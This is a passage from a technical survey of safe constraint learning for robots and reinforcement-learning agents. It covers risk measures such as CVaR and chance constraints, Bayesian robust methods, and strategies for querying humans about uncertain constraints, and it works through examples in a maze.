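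The researchers also measured what happens if a learner labels a point as allowed only when the estimate stays at or below zero after adding a margin for uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of states wrongly labelled safe, then the percentage wrongly labelled unsafe:

| Constraint | No margin | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 1.3 | 0 / 3.5 |
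| Tree | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 11.1 | 0.004 / 31.4 |
| Car on hills | 1.74 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 58.8 | 0.07 / 64.8 |
| Robot arm | 1.40 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 57.3 | 0.01 / 70.6 |
| Two boxes | 3.23 / 1.65 | 0.46 / 81.1 | 0.19 / 86.6 |

For the car, a safety margin of one standard deviation removed about four-fifths of the dangerous errors but raised the rate at which safe states were treated as unsafe from 0.4% to 59%. The increase was far smaller for the cup, which was wiped both inside and outside in the demonstrations. How much a margin overrestricts the robot evidently depends on how much of the constraint boundary the demonstrations have touched. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting plans stay near the data and may restrict the robot needlessly, but they point out that this also keeps it away from constraints the demonstrations never revealed.

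With a safety requirement of 90%, all eleven plans shown for the car and the tree-avoiding quadrotor satisfied the true constraint. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the 90% figure, because eleven independent plans that were each only 90% safe would all succeed about 31% of the time. The 90% figure also depends on the assumption that the true constraint is a typical draw from the Gaussian process, which favours smooth functions. The sharp corners of the two boxes violated that assumption and produced ripples in the estimate.

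Some of the same researchers later worked on two other methods. The 2025 active-learning method of Qiu and colleagues samples complete constraint functions from the Gaussian process. A planner that counts violations would need such samples, but this method uses them to choose new demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues object that the Gaussian-process approach scales poorly to large datasets and requires known dynamics. Their neural network avoids both problems but gives the planner a single constraint without probabilities.

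Their maze tests also show that planning with the true constraint doesn't always prevent violations. When they gave the planner the true map of the Zigzag maze for comparison, it still spent 6% of its steps in forbidden space because the controller cut corners. That is not much lower than the 9% reported earlier for the learned constraint. In the Disk maze, the violation rate was zero with the true map and 8% with the learned constraint, so the errors there came from the learned constraint.

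*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles execution errors by adding margins to a single learned constraint. The method tracks points on objects in a video and learns, for example, how far a rope must stay from an obstacle. It can then widen this distance to allow for errors in the camera's observations and in the learned model of how objects move. In the rope example, the required clearance rose from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres, although part of the increase came from illustrative rather than measured values. A separate margin covers errors that build up while the robot carries out the plan.

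The method never hit the obstacle in 1,000 simulated trials with a wheeled robot and 1,000 with an arm, and it avoided the obstacle in 92 of 100 trials with the rope. These margins cover errors in the size of a constraint the demonstrations revealed, but not a constraint that had no effect on the demonstrations. A planner that has learned only the constraint around cell a could therefore add any reasonable margin and still enter c.

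### What replanning takes for granted

The low violation counts in the quadrotor task are reassuring only if the robot can recover from a violation. Its first plan had a 31% chance of violating a constraint, and the fallback plans helped only because the quadrotor could exceed its effort limit, detect that it had done so, and continue. The arm likewise had to bump into the second box to discover it. If c is an open lift shaft, a robot that enters it cannot switch to a fallback plan.

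The safety requirement also applies to each plan separately, so the total risk can grow as an agent replans or starts new tasks. An agent that accepts an independent 10% risk ten times has a 65% chance of breaking at least one rule. A chance constraint limits only the probability of a violation, regardless of severity, so a scuffed door counts the same as a fall down a shaft.

In the maze, the agent can do better if it can see a danger before reaching it. Suppose a sign at the entrance to c shows whether the cell is closed. The agent can walk up to the sign, go through if c is open and turn back if it isn't. This policy satisfies the constraints whether they are {a} or {a, c}, which no fixed path to the goal does, and it reaches the goal half the time. Robust planning is therefore less restrictive when the agent can respond to what it observes, but only if observing is safe.

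Replanning may also take time that the agent doesn't have. Chou and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds to update the belief with a laser scan of 30,000 points, because the scan showed whether each point was free. Updating it after a single contact with the arm took 30 minutes, because any of 300 points could have been the one that touched something. They can compute some fallback plans in advance, but only if the model includes every obstacle the agent meets.

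Finally, the agent has to notice when it breaks a rule. A bump sensor detects a wall, but it wouldn't detect that c is a private room the robot must not enter. The method records any place the robot passes through without incident as safe, so after one unnoticed violation it would remove {a, c} from its belief, conclude that c is certainly allowed, and use route C from then on.

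## Setting the degree of caution with risk measures and confidence levels

A chance constraint doesn't account for how much harm a violation would do. If a user can quantify that harm, the agent can weigh it against what a plan would gain. The agent then needs a rule for how heavily to count unlikely bad outcomes, which could range from considering only the average outcome to considering only the worst case.

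### Between the average and the worst case

Suppose route B has closed and the agent believes that c is forbidden with probability 0.05. The agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 over the ten steps of route C, for a net gain of 10. If c is forbidden, the agent loses another 30 points by entering it, for a net loss of 20. It earns 0 points if it stays put.

The expected value of route C is $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 8.5$, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it. An agent that considers only the worst case compares −20 with 0 and stays where it is. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object to both extremes because passengers would not be happy with a self-driving car that avoids crashing only on average, and a car whose only goal was never to crash would never drive.

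Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases, which we can call $q$. The worst 10% of cases on route C consists of the 5% in which c is forbidden and another 5% in which it is allowed, so the CVaR is $(-20+10)/2 = -5$. An agent that uses this criterion stays put, even though the expected value is 8.5. The choice of $q$ sets the degree of caution:

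| Worst fraction $q$ | 5% or less | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of route C | −20 | −5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

A related measure, value at risk (VaR), is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction rather than the average within it. The 10% VaR of route C is 10, because the agent gains 10 in 95% of cases, and it would still be 10 if the agent lost 30 million in a violation. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a chance constraint is a limit on VaR. In their example, two plans both lose 1 with probability 0.4. With probability 0.4, the first loses 2 and the second loses 1.99. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the first loses 3 and the second loses 10 billion. The second plan is better by VaR at the 30% level but worse by CVaR. The Basel Committee, which writes guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

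When decisions come in sequence, an agent using CVaR can reject a plan that it would accept after the first step, whatever the outcome of that step. Suppose a plan is acceptable if its CVaR, here the average over the worst 20% of cases, is at least 0. After the first step, the agent is equally likely to be in a place where it will certainly earn 0 or in one where it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 10. The CVaR from either place is exactly 0, so the plan is acceptable. But before the first step the CVaR is −2.5, so the agent refuses to start. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, which removes the inconsistency but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

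### Mixing the two criteria

Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), which Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, gives weight to both the average and the bad cases. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from the learner's posterior, and $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the average performance of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward function. The agent considers only the expected value when $\lambda = 1$ and only the bad cases when $\lambda = 0$. Route C scores $8.5\lambda - 5(1-\lambda) = 13.5\lambda - 5$, so the agent takes it when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.37.

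A posterior usually comes as a list of samples, so BROIL uses a definition of CVaR that works for lists:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q[X] = \max_\sigma \Big(\sigma - \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma - X)\big]\Big).$$

For route C the best $\sigma$ is 10, which gives $10 - 1.5/0.1 = -5$. The simpler method of averaging every outcome no better than the VaR would wrongly give 8.5, because no outcome is better than 10 and the average would include all of them. The definition also turns the whole problem into a linear program, which a laptop can solve in a few hundred seconds for cases with thousands of states.

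BROIL deals with uncertain rewards rather than uncertain constraints. In one test, the learner saw a single demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The expert visited only white cells, but the demonstration didn't show how bad red cells were, and the shortest way out from one corner led through red. The policy optimized for the average reward took this shortcut, and so did the policy with $\lambda = 0$, which passed through one red cell. Some of the sampled reward functions gave white cells nearly as low a reward as red ones, so a long detour over white cells was also risky.

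Brown and colleagues then measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's. This time the policy with $\lambda = 0$ avoided red completely. A reward function that penalises white cells also lowers the demonstrator's return, so the comparison mostly cancels that risk. The same $\lambda$ can therefore produce different behaviour depending on how the user measures performance.

### What carries over to constraints

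A planner could use the same objective for constraints by replacing the sampled reward functions with sampled forbidden sets, such as those from BICRL. The score $\psi$ under each set would be the known reward minus a penalty for any violation. The problem with white cells would disappear, because the reward for a detour through cells known to be allowed is certain.

However, CVaR needs a number for how bad each violation is, and a hard constraint doesn't provide one. Suppose we count any violation as 1 and everything else as 0. If a plan breaks a rule with probability $p$, its average over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes is $p/q$, or 1 if $p$ is larger than $q$. Capping that average is the same as capping $p$, which is a chance constraint. CVaR adds something to a chance constraint only when some violations are worse than others. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized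 Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which assumes a known constraint, applies CVaR to a robot's speed, which can exceed the limit by a little or a lot. In the paper's navigation tasks, by contrast, the constrained quantity can only be 0 or 1.

BROIL's linear program also needs a finite set of states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with a version called PG-BROIL. It runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, and adjusts the policy with extra weight on the reward functions under which the policy does worst. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no extra data from the environment.

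One test of PG-BROIL resembles the problem of cell c. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and in the new tasks a region that no demonstration had entered sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The demonstrations gave no information about this region, so its weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to +1, but the average happened to be positive. A policy trained on the average reward spent 13.5 of its 200 steps in the region. PG-BROIL, with the same method of inferring the posterior and $\lambda = 0.15$, spent 1.7 steps there and stayed on the target about as well. These figures are means over only three training runs, and episodes varied widely. Still, they illustrate why averaging the reward is a poor way to handle a state the expert never visited, because the sign of the average there is weak evidence of whether the state is safe.

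### Asking for a confidence level

Some users may find it easier to choose a confidence level than a penalty for violations. Confidence-aware ICRL (CA-ICRL), by Subramanian and colleagues, takes a confidence level $p$ and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $p$.

Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the fraction of people who would judge trajectory $\tau$ safe. A neural network compares $\tau$ with each expert trajectory, and each comparison adds a fraction of a vote for or against. The totals determine a Beta distribution over $\phi(\tau)$, which can become narrower as the demonstrations accumulate. VICRL also uses Beta distributions but returns the mean. CA-ICRL instead returns the value $\phi^*(\tau)$ for which

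$$\Pr\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = p .$$

At 90% confidence, this is the tenth percentile. The table shows the effect on two distributions that both have a mean of 0.5:

| Distribution | 30% confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2), little evidence | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Beta(50, 50), much evidence | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

At high confidence levels, the method treats a trajectory as less acceptable when there is little evidence about it. Below 50%, a lack of evidence makes the trajectory look safer instead.

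Subramanian and colleagues used 150 expert trajectories to test all four confidence levels on one task, in which a simulated two-legged robot must not walk too far backwards. As the confidence level rose, the robot violated the constraint less often but also earned less reward. They report that the violation rate stayed below the limit at every level, which was 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% from the lowest confidence level to the highest.

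The other tasks used a confidence level of 70%. CA-ICRL's violation rate fell below 30% on four of the five simulated robots. The exception was Biased Pendulum, in which a cart has to balance a pole and earns more reward towards the forbidden side. Every method tested did badly on it, although CA-ICRL had fewer violations than the others.

Users can also use the method to decide whether they have enough demonstrations. They set a confidence level and a minimum reward, and if the learned policy's reward is below that minimum, they collect more demonstrations and train again. With the walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 trajectories, and the reward rose with each increase. Increasing the number to 20,000 brought only a small further improvement.

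A low reward can have other causes, though. The true constraint may rule out the reward the user wants, however many demonstrations there are. The demonstrations may also be of the wrong kind, such as trips along B when the agent needs to know about c.

### Whether few violations confirm the confidence level

Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as evidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one with 70% probability. But the violation rate is the share of runs in which the policy breaks the true constraint, which is different from the confidence level, the probability that the learned constraint forbids everything the true one does.

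The violation rate can be low even when the learned constraint is very likely to be too permissive, and vice versa. On the original map, an agent that has learned the forbidden set {a} takes route B, so its violation rate is zero even if the true set is {a, c} and its constraint is therefore too permissive. A robot that has learned the constraint perfectly may still slide into forbidden places on a wet floor. These experiments added random noise to the simulated robots' movements, so even a correct constraint would not guarantee a low violation rate. For the same reason, the high rate on Biased Pendulum doesn't prove that the learned constraint was too permissive.

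The percentile also applies to each trajectory separately, so it does not give the same confidence in the whole constraint. If ten trajectories each have an independent 70% chance of a sufficiently strict score, the chance that all ten do is less than 3%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, but the method does not account for how they are related.

A direct test would compare learned constraints with known ones across many tasks. For each task, researchers would learn a constraint from a fresh set of demonstrations, then count how often the learned constraint forbids everything the true one does. At 70% confidence, that should happen in at least 70% of tasks. Subramanian and colleagues measured the calibration error of the network's predictions for individual trajectories, but that doesn't show how often the learned constraint is strict enough. They also acknowledge that their method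 can't guarantee that a policy will obey the true constraint.

### Chance and lack of data need separate protection

Compare route C with a slippery route that also gains 10. On the slippery route, the agent knows exactly which cell is forbidden but has a 5% chance of sliding into it, at a cost of 30. One trip along either route has the same distribution of outcomes. But on route C the uncertainty is epistemic, and on the slippery route it is aleatoric. Whether a risk measure detects the danger depends on how the planner applies it:

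| How the planner calculates CVaR, with $q$ = 10% | Route C | Slippery route |
|---|---|---|
| Average the runs under each possible constraint, then take the worst 10% of constraints | −5 | 8.5 |
| Use one estimated constraint that allows c, then take the worst 10% of runs | 10 | −5 |
| Take the worst 10% of all outcomes | −5 | −5 |

BROIL uses the first calculation. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines an equivalent measure for uncertainty about how the environment works. Both would rate the slippery route at its expected value, however cautious the setting. The second calculation protects against slipping but does not account for the possibility that c is forbidden.

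In another of Javed and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish while avoiding a grey area. They compared PG-BROIL with the imitation method GAIL and with RAIL, a version of GAIL that accounts for the risk of bad luck but not for uncertainty about the reward. On average, GAIL spent 3.7 steps in the grey area and picked up 2.2 pieces of rubbish, RAIL spent 2.2 steps there and picked up 1.1 pieces, and PG-BROIL spent 0.1 steps there and picked up 8.4 pieces. The comparison somewhat favours PG-BROIL over RAIL, because PG-BROIL learned from ranked pairs of demonstrations while RAIL had only the better one from each pair. Javed and colleagues also reported PG-BROIL's results at the best value of $\lambda$ they found.

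The third calculation covers both dangers. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies it to an agent that is unsure how its environment works. The paper proves that CVaR at level $q$ equals the expected return against an imaginary adversary who can make any course of events up to $1/q$ times as likely. With $q$ = 10%, the limit is ten times, so the adversary could make a bad model of the environment five times as likely and a bad sequence of events within it twice as likely.

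One of Rigter and colleagues' experiments shows what can go wrong if an agent averages its models first. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet over six rounds without knowing its chance of winning. Its prior gives an average chance of 91% of winning each round. If 91% were the known probability, the chance of losing two given rounds in a row would be only 0.8%. Allowing for the possibility that the game is a very bad one raises that chance to 5%. With $q$ = 3%, a planner that used the averaged model ended up with nothing in its worst 3% of games. Their method hardly ever bet and kept 9.98 units.

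*SENTINEL* (2021) measures the two kinds of risk separately before combining them, so a user can be more cautious about one than the other. That could suit constraint learning, because an agent can reduce its uncertainty about c by gathering information, but not the randomness caused by a slippery floor.

### Handling both when learning constraints

Uncertainty-aware ICRL (UAICRL), the method of Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different technique for each kind of uncertainty. For chance, it learns the whole distribution of a policy's total cost and caps the CVaR instead of the average:

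$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_q\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

(The method also rewards some randomness in the policy, which this formula leaves out.) For costs, the worst cases are the highest. The two earlier robots both have an expected cost of 0.5, but the one that spends 50 steps in the hazard zone in 1% of runs has an average cost of 5 over its worst 10% of runs, while the one that spends a single step there in half of all runs has an average of 1. CVaR therefore penalizes the rare long visits more, whereas a chance constraint would more readily rule out the frequent short ones.

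To measure uncertainty caused by a lack of data, UAICRL estimates mutual information, which is how much the constraint network would learn from a label showing whether an unfamiliar trajectory is allowed. The method does this by randomly switching off parts of the network to get several different versions. If half the versions give a 99% probability that a trajectory is allowed and the other half give 1%, the mutual information is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. If every version gives 50%, the mutual information is zero, although the average prediction is the same.

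Training is meant to reduce this quantity, partly by adding artificial trajectories. One generator learns from the expert's trajectories and another from those of the current policy. Each receives a reward for ending where a recorded trajectory ended. The method labels the first generator's trajectories as allowed and the second's as forbidden. In a grid world, this removed some unnecessary constraints that an earlier method had learned.

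These labels are guesses, however. A generated trip along route C would end at the goal, as the expert's trips did, so the method could label it as allowed without any evidence about c. The policy receives only one cost estimate for each state and action, and the CVaR accounts for bad luck under that estimate but not for the possibility that the estimate is wrong. So although UAICRL is designed to reduce epistemic uncertainty, it doesn't make the policy averse to whatever remains.

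Xu and Liu tested the method in three grid worlds where a random action replaced the agent's choice 1% of the time. With this method, the agent violated the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best competing method in each world. The next table gives the results for five simulated robots with noisy movements, averaged over four training runs. The reward counts only what the robot earned before its first violation.

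| Task | Risk level $q$ | Violation rate, UAICRL / VICRL | Reward, UAICRL / VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.57 | 1,714 / 615 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.37 | 1,314 / 642 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0 / 0 | 400 / 92 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 177 / 106 |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.91 | 0.26 / 0.14 |

UAICRL earned more reward on every task, but it clearly reduced violations only on the two tasks with a risk level of 0.25. By the paper's formula, a level of 0.95 averages over the worst 95% of cases, which is almost the same as the expected cost. Five tasks are too few to show that the risk level caused the difference, and Walker had no violations to prevent. In a separate experiment that gave the agents the true constraint, CVaR at 0.25 led to fewer violations than expected cost in most cases, though it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward.

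### Choosing the level

The penalty for a violation and the worst fraction $q$ partly do the same job. If a plan gains $G$ and has a probability $p$ of a violation that costs $K$, its CVaR is

$$G - \frac{pK}{q} \qquad \text{for } q \ge p .$$

Averaging over the worst 10% of cases ($q = 0.1$) is like multiplying the penalty by ten. A user who has already exaggerated the penalty for safety and then chooses a small $q$ counts the same caution twice. It seems better to base the penalty on the actual harm and use $q$ to set the attitude to risk.

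Neither setting helps if the learner has ruled out the danger. If it has settled on {a}, then $p$ is zero for cell c and no penalty will keep the agent out of it. *RACER* (2024), a method for fast off-road driving, relies on a similar distinction. Larger penalties can make an agent avoid risks that come from chance, but making it cautious about missing data requires a risk measure over the agent's uncertainty.

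Very small values of $q$ also cause practical problems. With 1,000 sampled constraints, the worst 1% contains only ten, so the estimate depends heavily on which ten the sampler drew. Putting all the weight on the bad cases can also make training unstable. In a navigation test by Javed and colleagues, the policy with $\lambda = 0$ did worse than the one with $\lambda = 0.2$ on both expected return and CVaR.

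The right degree of caution depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum cleaner can risk being wrong. The right degree also depends on how much caution lowers average performance. In a simulated driving task, Rigter and colleagues' method with $q$ = 3% raised the average score in the worst 3% of journeys from 5.6 to 23.5, but the overall average fell from 50.2 to 29.6. Plotting these two averages for several settings shows a user how much overall performance each step towards caution would sacrifice.

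Published settings are a weak guide to how cautious a planner should be. Subramanian and colleagues found that confidence levels of 70% to 80% best balanced reward against violations, but they could count violations only because they knew the true constraints. Someone who has to infer the constraints can't tune the level that way. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people judge risks in the same kind of task.

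## Reducing the uncertainty by asking and exploring

A risk measure helps an agent act while it is unsure about cell c. Sometimes the agent can do better by finding out whether c is forbidden, by asking someone who knows or by exploring. But a question takes somebody's time, and exploring may break a rule.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose route B has closed, reaching the goal is worth 20 and route C costs 10. Cell c is forbidden with probability 0.5, and a violation costs $V$. An answer costs 2. The agent has three options:

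- Taking route C without asking is worth $10 - V/2$ on average.
- Declining the task is worth 0.
- Asking first, and going only if c is allowed, is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 3$.

Asking is better than declining, and when $V$ exceeds 14 it is also better than acting. If the penalty for asking were more than 5, declining would be better.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that c is forbidden, $G$ the gain from the trip and $q$ the penalty for asking. Asking is better than going without asking if $p(V-G) > q$, and better than declining if $(1-p)G > q$. With $V = 30$, the agent should ask when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.8. Below that range it should go without asking, and above it the agent should decline, because the trip is too unlikely to be allowed to justify the question.

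An answer has no value if it can't change what the agent does. While route B is open, the agent takes B whatever the answer about c is. An answer can also be useful on more than one trip. A question that costs 8 isn't worth asking for one trip, but it is for two, because the expected gain is then 10.

These figures assume that the answer is always right. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, in either direction, asking is worth $3 - 0.025V$, so the agent should not ask once $V$ exceeds 120. One person's answer may not be enough to rule out a hazard as serious as an open lift shaft.

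### Choosing which side effects to ask about

A robot usually has several things it could ask about, but a person won't tolerate a long list of questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch in an office. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes would require moving a box or opening a door. The user hasn't mentioned the carpet, the box or the door. The robot sorts the features of its environment into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the uncertain ones unchanged unless the user says it may change them.

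Many unknown features don't matter, because the robot would never want to change them. An algorithm called DomPolicies finds the ones that do:

1. Find the best policy if the robot may change every unknown feature, and record which ones it changes.
2. Put some combination of the recorded features off limits, find the best policy again, and record any new features it changes.
3. Repeat until the recorded features have no untested combinations left.

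Zhang, Durfee and Singh prove that the algorithm finds every policy that could turn out to be best, whatever the user's answers. In the office, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, while a third box and another door are not. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11 because an earlier solution covers them.

The robot may then ask one question about at most $k$ features. It already knows one safe way to reach the switch and wants to find a better one. Let $u(Q,\Phi)$ be the value of the best policy it can safely follow after asking about the features in $Q$, if $\Phi$ is the set the user would really let it change. The maximum regret of a question is

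$$\mathrm{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,\Phi}\,\big[\,u(Q',\Phi) - u(Q,\Phi)\,\big],$$

where $Q'$ is any other question of the same size. This is the most the robot could lose by having asked $Q$ instead of something else, and the method picks the question for which it is smallest.

Suppose a robot knows a safe route worth 4. A route through cell c would be worth 10, and one through a door 7. If the robot asks about c, the worst case is that c is forbidden and the door was allowed, for a regret of $7 - 4 = 3$. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and c was allowed, for a regret of $10 - 4 = 6$. It therefore asks about c.

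This choice ignores probabilities. If c were 99% likely to be forbidden and the door 99% likely to be allowed, asking about c would improve the robot's route by only 0.06 on average, while asking about the door would improve it by 2.97. Minimax regret makes sense when nobody knows how likely each answer is, but a learner with a good posterior should use that posterior.

The researchers tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a question as good as the best one found by exhaustive search, and took much less time than that search as $k$ grew. A greedy method, which builds up the question a few features at a time, did about as well when $k$ was small. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When $k$ was close to ten, even random questions were good.

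A badly chosen question may waste the user's time, but it can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot changes only what the user has approved. This matters because on large problems the robot will have to choose its questions by rough approximation. But this safety depends on the robot's list of features. In one of the paper's examples, an open door lets the cat escape. If the robot's model had no feature for whether a door is open, the robot would never ask about it.

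### Asking when no safe plan is known

The 2018 method needs a safe plan to start from, and there isn't one on the map with route B closed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. It knows how likely each feature is to be allowed and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

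Suppose two routes to a switch share a corridor and then go through different doors. The corridor is allowed with probability 0.5 and each door with probability 0.6. Asking about the corridor first takes 1.7 questions on average, because if the corridor is forbidden, both routes are ruled out and no more questions are needed. Picking the route most likely to be safe and asking first about the part most likely to be allowed, which is a door, takes 2.24 questions on average.

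To find such questions, the method tracks its progress towards proving either that a safe route exists or that none does. No safe route exists if every route contains a forbidden feature. The two routes here are {corridor, door 1} and {corridor, door 2}. A safe route exists if the robot has an approved feature from each minimal set of features that would block every route if forbidden. Here those sets are {corridor} and {door 1, door 2}.

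The simpler of two scoring rules adds up the expected progress on both lists. For a feature $\phi$ that is allowed with probability $p_\phi$, the score is

$$h(\phi) = p_\phi\,\frac{\text{blocking sets containing }\phi}{\text{all remaining blocking sets}} + (1-p_\phi)\,\frac{\text{routes containing }\phi}{\text{all remaining routes}} .$$

The corridor scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$ and each door scores 0.5, so the robot asks about the corridor.

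This rule can ask more questions than necessary when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the corridor is allowed with probability 0.9 and each door with probability 0.1, there is probably no safe route, and the quickest way to prove it is to ask about the doors. The simple rule still starts with the corridor and needs 2.71 questions on average. The second rule, which accounts for how likely a safe route is to exist, starts with a door and needs 2.09.

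In 6-by-6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. They were also far faster than computing that strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. The second rule also did best in a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, with five seconds allowed to list routes and blocking sets. The researchers have no proof of how close either rule comes to the optimum in general.

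The method doesn't consider whether reaching the goal is worth the questions, though. In the example with the unlikely doors, the probability that a safe route exists is only 0.17. If completing the trip earned a reward of 10 and each question carried a penalty of 2, a robot that kept asking until it knew whether a safe route existed would lose about 2.5 on average. It would do better to give up without asking, or perhaps to hand the task to a human mentor.

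Both papers also assume that the answers are independent, so an answer about one carpet gives no information about the next. But real rules often cover whole categories. Zhang, Durfee and Singh suggest that if all boxes have the same status, the robot needs to ask about only one. A posterior over complete constraints wouldn't need a special rule for this, since one answer would change the probability of every related cell.

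### Labels, comparisons and new demonstrations

So far the robot has asked for a label, a yes or no about one thing. It could also ask someone to compare two recorded trips, or to demonstrate a new one from a starting point the robot chooses. The table shows how one answer changes the probability that c is forbidden, starting from 0.5 and using the noisy expert with $\beta = 1$. For the comparison, a violation carries a penalty of 5, as in the earlier ranking example. For the new demonstration, the expert starts on one side of c and the goal is on the other, so the trip takes 2 steps through c or 8 steps around it.

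| Request | Answer | Probability that c is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Another trip from the usual start | Route B | 0.504 |
| Comparison of trips along B and C | B is better | 0.55 |
| Comparison of trips along B and C | C is better | 0.43 |
| Trip from one side of c to the other | Goes around | 0.998 |
| Trip from one side of c to the other | Goes through | 0 |
| Label for c | Yes or no | 1 or 0 |

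A label gives the most information, if the person can provide one. BICRL's posterior can show which cell to ask about, but people may not understand a question about a particular arrangement of a robot's joints. To give a demonstration, they only have to do the task. One well-chosen trip is far stronger evidence about c than the 163 ordinary trips along B needed to reach 95%.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires even less from a person, who watches the robot and stops the run when it becomes unsafe. This is easier than steering the robot back or drawing the safe boundary. But the robot has to become unsafe before anyone stops it, so the method suits dangers that a person can catch in time.

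The Gaussian-process method of Qiu and colleagues chooses where new demonstrations should start and end. Each round works as follows:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the points where earlier demonstrations pressed against the constraint.
2. Draw several complete constraint functions from it.
3. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process is least certain.
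4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them would probably touch the real boundary near that point.
5. Ask for a demonstration between them, then return to step 1.

Step 4 depends on the shape of the boundary. If the obstacle bulges outwards, the start and goal should be on opposite sides of the bulge, so that the path has to bend around it. A boundary that curves inwards needs a different arrangement. Because the shape is unknown, the learner tries both arrangements.

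Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the percentage of test points that each method mislabelled as safe or unsafe:

| Task | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 0.04 | 2.12 |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 0 | 0.88 |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 0.44 | 5.08 |
| Quadcopter | 0.81 | 5.77 |

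Most of the difference was near the edges of obstacles, where a planner looking for a short path is likely to go. But the simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser, so these figures don't show how well people could respond to such requests. The method also accepted starts and goals with only a 55% estimated chance of being safe, and in one arrangement a start with only 30%. That is harmless if a person can refuse the request, but not if a robot drives to the start on its own.

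A learner also needs good uncertainty estimates to choose good questions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several reward-learning methods that chose their own queries in grid worlds. One, AVRIL, stopped improving after ten queries, apparently because its uncertainty estimates hardly changed in response to the answers. The paper's own method nearly matched a much slower sampling method in the grid worlds, and it did substantially better than random querying on a simulated lunar lander.

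Another pitfall is to ask wherever the expert is hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner may know the best action in a state and still be unsure how often the expert takes it. Learning how often does little to help an agent act well. Likewise with constraints, an agent doesn't need to know the exact shape of an obstacle it will never go near.

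### Exploring to learn what the expert would do

Yue and colleagues study a learner that doesn't know exactly where its actions lead. It has to move around to find out, and in every state it visits, it sees what the expert would do. This provides more information than recordings of the expert's own trips. Suppose route B is open and the learner has walked along route C to the cell just before c. From there, the goal is 5 steps away through c, or 11 if the learner goes back and takes B. The expert would turn back only if c were forbidden, so the learner can tell from the expert's choice whether c is allowed.

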